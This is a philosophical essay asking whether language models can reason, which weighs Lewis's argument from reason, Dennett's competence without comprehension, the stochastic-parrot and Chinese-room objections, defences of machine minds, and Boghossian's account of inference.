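Taliaferro objects that a scientist could know everything about a person's brain without knowing what the person was thinking. If thoughts were brain processes, he argues, whatever is true of one would be true of the other. But failing to recognise something under a description doesn't show that there are two things. An engineer could have a complete list of the voltages in a chess computer and not realise that it had just escaped checkmate, even though the escape doesn't require a separate, non-physical event. Conscious feelings may be a harder case, since it isn't obvious that any description of the brain would reveal what pain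 is like. Inference looks more like the escape from checkmate, because it consists at least partly in how some states lead to others.

Another difficulty is that logical rules aren't physical. Peter van Inwagen points out, against a related argument by William Hasker, that a rule of inference is an abstract object and abstract objects don't influence anything. Taliaferro grants that the rule may have no power and says that a person's grasp of it has the influence instead. That seems right, but it makes the naturalist's task easier, because naturalists then have to explain only how a brain could come to follow logic, not how logic acts on neurons. A transistor circuit in a calculator already does something similar for addition.

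Oppy also stresses that brain states count as thoughts partly because evolution, upbringing and surroundings have shaped them appropriately. Training shapes a model's internal states too, and the rest of the dispute is about whether it does so appropriately.

### Borrowed rationality

The most obvious objection to Lewis is that computers are purely material and computers reason, so a purely material thing can reason. *Why Lewis Wouldn't Buy the Computer Argument* (2014), a post on Reppert's blog drawn from work by Peter S. Williams, sets out this objection in order to reject it.

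Defenders of Lewis usually answer that a computer's rationality belongs to the people who made it. Lewis's own comparison with a radio fits this reply. What a listener hears depends on the radio's condition, but people believe the news because it comes from a newsreader, and they wouldn't believe it if the radio itself had generated it.

The science teacher Rebekah Valerius applies the reply to AI in *Mind Over Matter* (2026), an episode of the intelligent design podcast ID the Future. She says that matter doesn't know what a syllogism is, and that a language model reflects the intelligence of its programmers. In her example, a model writes "red" before "apple" because the words often occur together, while the people who made it know what red looks like. She thinks AI strengthens the argument from reason, because it shows that a model's intelligence has to come from an outside intelligence.

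The claim that a machine's reasoning is borrowed from its programmers fits a pocket calculator, whose designers understood every operation. It fits trained models less well, because their programmers wrote the training procedure, not the methods that training found. Valerius could rightly say that a model also borrows from the people who wrote its training text. But a borrowed ability doesn't always keep depending on its source, just as a candle lit from another candle burns by itself. A model that proves a theorem nobody had proved before is like that candle, at least in its ability to reach correct conclusions.

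Defenders of the argument from reason also believe that human reason is derived. Reese quotes Reppert's suggestion that God might give his creatures some measure of his own rationality. If people really reason with an ability that came from another mind, then getting an ability from other minds can't by itself show that a machine doesn't reason. Valerius needs a further difference, such as that people have immaterial minds and machines don't. She does hold something like this, but then her conclusion rests mainly on that difference, and the claim that machines borrow their ability adds very little support.

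### Competence without comprehension

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Daniel Dennett reversed the order that Lewis and Valerius assume, arguing that understanding comes late and is built out of abilities that involve no understanding. He called these abilities "competence without comprehension". Natural selection produces wings without any understanding of aerodynamics, and Alan Turing showed that a machine can calculate without understanding what arithmetic is.

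*Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, a critical article, discusses one of Dennett's favourite comparisons, between a termite mound and Antoni Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona, the Sagrada Família. The two can look remarkably alike, but Gaudí planned the basilica in advance, while no termite has a plan of the mound. The article calls it puzzling that Dennett also thinks a brain resembles a termite colony, since no single neuron understands architecture either. Dennett thinks an explanation of Gaudí should work this way, through parts that lack his understanding. Taliaferro quotes him as saying in 1976 that psychology "must not explain intelligence in terms of intelligence". If a little clerk in the head did the understanding, the clerk's understanding would still need to be explained.

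Dennett divides the work among clerks who each need to know less. For long addition, one clerk might handle a column, helped by another who only looks up sums of single digits and a third who only writes down a carried 1. A switch can replace a clerk with so little to do. Understanding addition also includes noticing an absurd total, explaining why carrying works and adapting the method to other number systems. Dennett would treat each of these as another competence, and someone with more of them as understanding addition better.

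Valerius objects that Dennett uses rational inference to argue that rationality is an illusion. The objection would be serious if Dennett had argued that, but he explains how rationality arises, which isn't the same as denying that it exists. Explaining Pascal's calculator by its gears doesn't make its addition an illusion. The objection works better against the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, whom Taliaferro quotes as saying that people are mistaken to think their conscious thoughts bring about what they do. If that were true, Rosenberg's own arguments couldn't have led him to his conclusion.

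A critic can still say that no set of competences amounts to seeing why a conclusion follows, and Dennett's account doesn't prove otherwise. It does remove the assumption that understanding must be present from the start, and it leaves open how much any particular model comprehends.

### Superfluous or impossible?

Arguments about language models follow much the same pattern, with training in place of nature. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine arguments that use a model's origin or mechanism to deny that it has a mind. The objection is sometimes that a mental explanation is superfluous because another explanation already covers the behaviour, and sometimes that the model's history or make-up rules one out. The table summarises their examples.

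| Appeals to | Mind is superfluous | Mind is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It reports feelings because its training text contained such reports | It never learned by communicating with anyone, so it can't understand language |
| Mechanism | It seems to assert things, but predicting the next token explains this | It has no body, and only things with bodies feel pain |

An argument that a mental explanation is superfluous has to meet two conditions. The mental and non-mental explanations must compete, so that accepting one means giving up the other, and the non-mental explanation must be better. Grzankowski and colleagues think these conditions are harder to meet than people suppose. A chess player's neurons explain why she moved her bishop, but her plan can explain it too. Likewise, "it only predicts the next token" describes a model's task but not how the model performs it. Continuing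 "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a logic problem as well as a prediction problem.

They also object that explanations such as "it's just matrix multiplication" fit anything a model could write and so predict nothing. The claim that a model can work out what people believe is riskier and more useful, because it implies that the model will succeed on similar tasks.

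Memorisation and inference are rival explanations of a model's answer, as in the case of Dallas and Austin, but token prediction is compatible with either. The word "reasoning" explains little by itself, so anyone who uses it should say which steps they think the model took.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that some arguments of this kind succeed. A model's training text is full of people describing their feelings, so we can plausibly explain why the model describes feelings without supposing that it has any. The same applies to remarks in a chain of thought such as "I can see that this follows". Mathematicians often write such things, so a model would write them whether or not it saw that the step followed.

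### The case against machine reasoning

The best-known exclusion argument comes from Emily Bender and her colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper. They argue that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" (quoted by Grzankowski and colleagues), and that readers supply the meaning themselves.

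Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the idea the year before with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It can manage small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and she has only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give her any useful advice.

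The example was wrong as a prediction, because ordinary models can now give sensible advice about bears. Bender could answer that this only shows how much people have written about bears, and that the model still doesn't know what a bear is. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that predicting what people write, or what they will approve of, may well require a model to represent what they think and intend. They also point out that it is hard to prove that it doesn't. Even if Bender is right about meaning, some inferences don't depend on knowing what the words stand for. Anyone can infer from "all glorps are red" and "this is a glorp" that this is red, without knowing what a glorp is.

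Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg object in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that a model learns from past data, while people can form a theory that goes against most of the data and then test it. Before 1903, failed attempts and the opinions of eminent scientists suggested that powered flight was hopeless. The Wright brothers divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and solved each part. A system that only predicted what its sources would say would have repeated the scientists' view. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, call this conclusion a "data-belief asymmetry" and say it implies that language models must always be incomplete reasoners.

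This argument is strong against pure text prediction but weaker against models that also learn from checks on their answers, because a proof checker can reward a model for a valid proof that most mathematicians were wrong. Experiments can provide such checks in science, but much more slowly, so Felin and Holweg's doubts have more force there.

The computer scientist J. Mark Bishop goes furthest, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2021) that no computation is enough for understanding. He relies partly on John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book well enough to answer questions in Chinese. He also makes his own argument, which compares a program to a counter. A program that runs on one fixed input passes through a series of states, say A, B, C and D. A counter that shows 1, 2, 3 and 4 passes through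 the same series if we pair 1 with A, 2 with B and so on. If running the program were enough for consciousness, the counter would be conscious too, and so would nearly everything else that changes.

The usual reply, which David Chalmers developed, is that the program would have done something different with a different input, whereas the counter would have gone on counting. Bishop answers that what a machine would have done with an input it never received can't affect what it experiences now. That is a reasonable claim about experience but a much less plausible one about reasoning. Whether the juror convicted because of the evidence depends partly on what he would have done if the evidence had been different. So Bishop's argument threatens machine reasoning only if reasoning requires consciousness.

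### The case for machine reasoning

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite extreme in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. Answering a question normally requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and acting requires intentions. They conclude from links like these that advanced language models have understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions, though they leave consciousness aside. They think it is a fallacy to argue that a model can't have a mind because it "just" predicts words. When critics say that models lack something, such as a body, they reply either that models have it or that thinkers don't need it.

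The links are plausible, but they work in both directions. Someone who is sure that a model has no beliefs can conclude that it doesn't answer questions in the full sense, just as a calculator doesn't. Cappelen and Dever reply that people mean such descriptions literally. Their reply gives the critic some reason to say what is missing, but it doesn't settle what the model has.

Kempt and Lavie agree with Bender that earlier models lacked understanding, and they don't think newer ones have acquired it. But newer models write out steps, learn from what they have written and correct themselves, which a parrot can't do. Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as solving problems or producing new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that this "can be purely behavioral". They point out that children learn much of their reasoning by copying other people, long before they grasp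 the principles.

The weak point is the phrase "one's own intellectual capacity". If behaviour were enough, Block's machine that looks up stored replies would be reasoning. If the phrase is meant to exclude that machine, then what happens inside matters too. Kempt and Lavie also report experiments in which the model got the same result when meaningless filler tokens replaced the written steps, but failed without either. Steps that look like reasoning may therefore sometimes help only by letting the model do more computation.

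*The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) offers a different kind of support. It argues that most of modern AI relies on a single kind of learning, by small corrections of error. Associationists had long thought that minds learn in roughly this way. Their critics replied that such a simple mechanism could never produce structured thought, and Rothschild quotes a philosopher who in 2002 still claimed "principled reasons" for thinking so. Systems that learn by correcting errors have since solved olympiad mathematics problems.

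The history in Rothschild's paper should make people wary of concluding that a learning process is limited in what it can produce because it is simple. But the paper is about how people learn, so it doesn't show that models reason. He also says that the learning mechanism succeeds only inside architectures that the early associationists never imagined.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) take a position between the two camps in *How LLMs Might Think*, suggesting that language models may think without reasoning. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue from considerations about rationality that language models don't think. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that thinking needn't be rational, and that if models think at all, they probably do so only by association, as when "salt" brings "pepper" to mind without any inference.

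An old riddle shows what such thinking might look like. A boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Grzankowski and colleagues describe how models gave this answer even to a version in which the mother died in the crash. They compare this with a human mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Both mistakes look associative, but people who make the second can also reason, so a few such errors don't show that a model can't.

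### Boghossian's condition

Paul Boghossian proposed a widely discussed account of inference, which distinguishes it from association, in *What Is Inference?* (2014). To infer something, he says, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. His example is a depressive who thinks "I'm having so much fun" and is led by habit to think "but there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second, but the depressive hasn't inferred the second from the first, because he doesn't regard his fun as evidence of suffering.

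This condition is close to what Lewis wanted in 1960. The important difference is that it doesn't rule out that taking premises to support a conclusion is a physical process. It also places no requirement on a thinker's origin, so Bender's argument bears on it only if a system with the wrong history can't have premises.

It is harder to say what "taking" is. If it means also believing that the premises support the conclusion, it leads to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. The thinker would need another belief to get from the premises and this belief to the conclusion, and so on. Boghossian was aware of the problem and suggested that following a rule of inference may be impossible to analyse further.

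Others think the condition demands too much of people. Susanna Siegel imagines someone in a queue at the post office who overhears a clerk talking to a customer and comes to believe the clerk is kind. He couldn't say which remarks persuaded him. He seems to have inferred it from what he heard, but he may never have taken anything in particular to support it.

On a more modest reading, a thinker takes premises to support a conclusion by treating them as support. The conclusion should change when the support changes and stay the same when something irrelevant changes. An example is the argument "Every key in the drawer is brass, and this key is from the drawer, so this key is brass."

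| Change to the argument | What an inference should give | What association might give |
|---|---|---|
| "Brass" becomes "glass" | This key is glass | Brass, since keys are usually metal |
| "Every" becomes "hardly any" | This key is probably not brass | Brass |
| The key is from somewhere else | No conclusion | Brass |
| "The drawer is oak" is added | This key is brass | Brass, or perhaps oak |

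The models that failed on the altered riddle fit the right-hand column, while models that reliably solve reworded problems fit the middle column better. This behaviour isn't conclusive, because the change in the premises might affect the answer through some shortcut. Researchers can also check the steps inside a model.

On this reading, the same model can reach one conclusion by inference and another without it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku identified Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin, that step helped to produce its answer. When it worked backwards from a suggested answer, its written premises were not why it reached the conclusion, so it failed the condition. People fail in the same way. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right. They said they chose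 it for its quality, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that shoppers never reason.

But the modest reading may be too generous. A pocket calculator also changes its answer when the numbers change, and few people would say that it regards 7 and 5 as supporting the answer 12. One could also require that a reasoner can tell good support from bad, object to a faulty step and withdraw a conclusion when someone exposes the fault. Unlike calculators, language models can do this to some extent. But a proof checker also rejects faulty steps, so to exclude it the requirement would have to cover many kinds of criticism, including criticism of informal arguments. Dennett would expect systems to have more or fewer of these abilities, with no sharp line between those that reason and those that don't.

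Someone who thinks that taking must be a conscious experience of seeing the support will reject all of this. On that view, nobody has shown that any model meets the condition. Kempt and Lavie could accept this, because their simulated reasoning doesn't have to meet the condition. Cappelen and Dever would have to reject the view, because they say that models understand but don't claim that models are conscious.

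### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about how models work, and others are about what should count as reasoning.

| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did these premises lead the model to this conclusion? | Changing the premises, or the steps inside the model |
| Does the model represent what its reader believes? | Looking for such representations and altering them |
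| Can a model back a correct theory against received opinion? | Training one on old texts and testing it on later discoveries |
| Must a reasoner consciously see the support? | An argument about the concept |
| Must words have the right history to mean anything? | An argument about meaning |

Bender's claim that models have no representation of their reader's mind can be tested with evidence, although she presents it almost as a matter of definition. Felin and Holweg's claim is also more testable than it looks. Bishop's isn't, because his argument would apply to a computer however well it performed.

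Even the empirical questions involve some choice about what a concept includes, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the specificity problem. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a model without feelings has no beliefs. If it only tends to accompany beliefs in humans, the model may have them. A test can show whether the discomfort is present, but not whether belief requires it.

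Their solution is to specify a lean version of the state and ask whether models have it. For belief, they use Jerry Fodor's account, on which believing something means having an internal state with the right content that plays the right causal role. A model might have beliefs in this sense without everything that accompanies human beliefs. They are more cautious about rational deliberation, which they list with consciousness among the states that may require more. The same method could still work for inference, using the modest reading of Boghossian's condition as the lean version.

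People can test a definition of reasoning against cases they already agree about, so the choice of definition isn't arbitrary. A definition that counted every calculator as a reasoner would be too broad for most purposes. One that required thinkers to state all their grounds would exclude the man at the post office and much ordinary human thought. If a definition excludes anything that physical causes fully explain, anyone who adopts it must accept either that human minds are partly non-physical or that humans don't reason.
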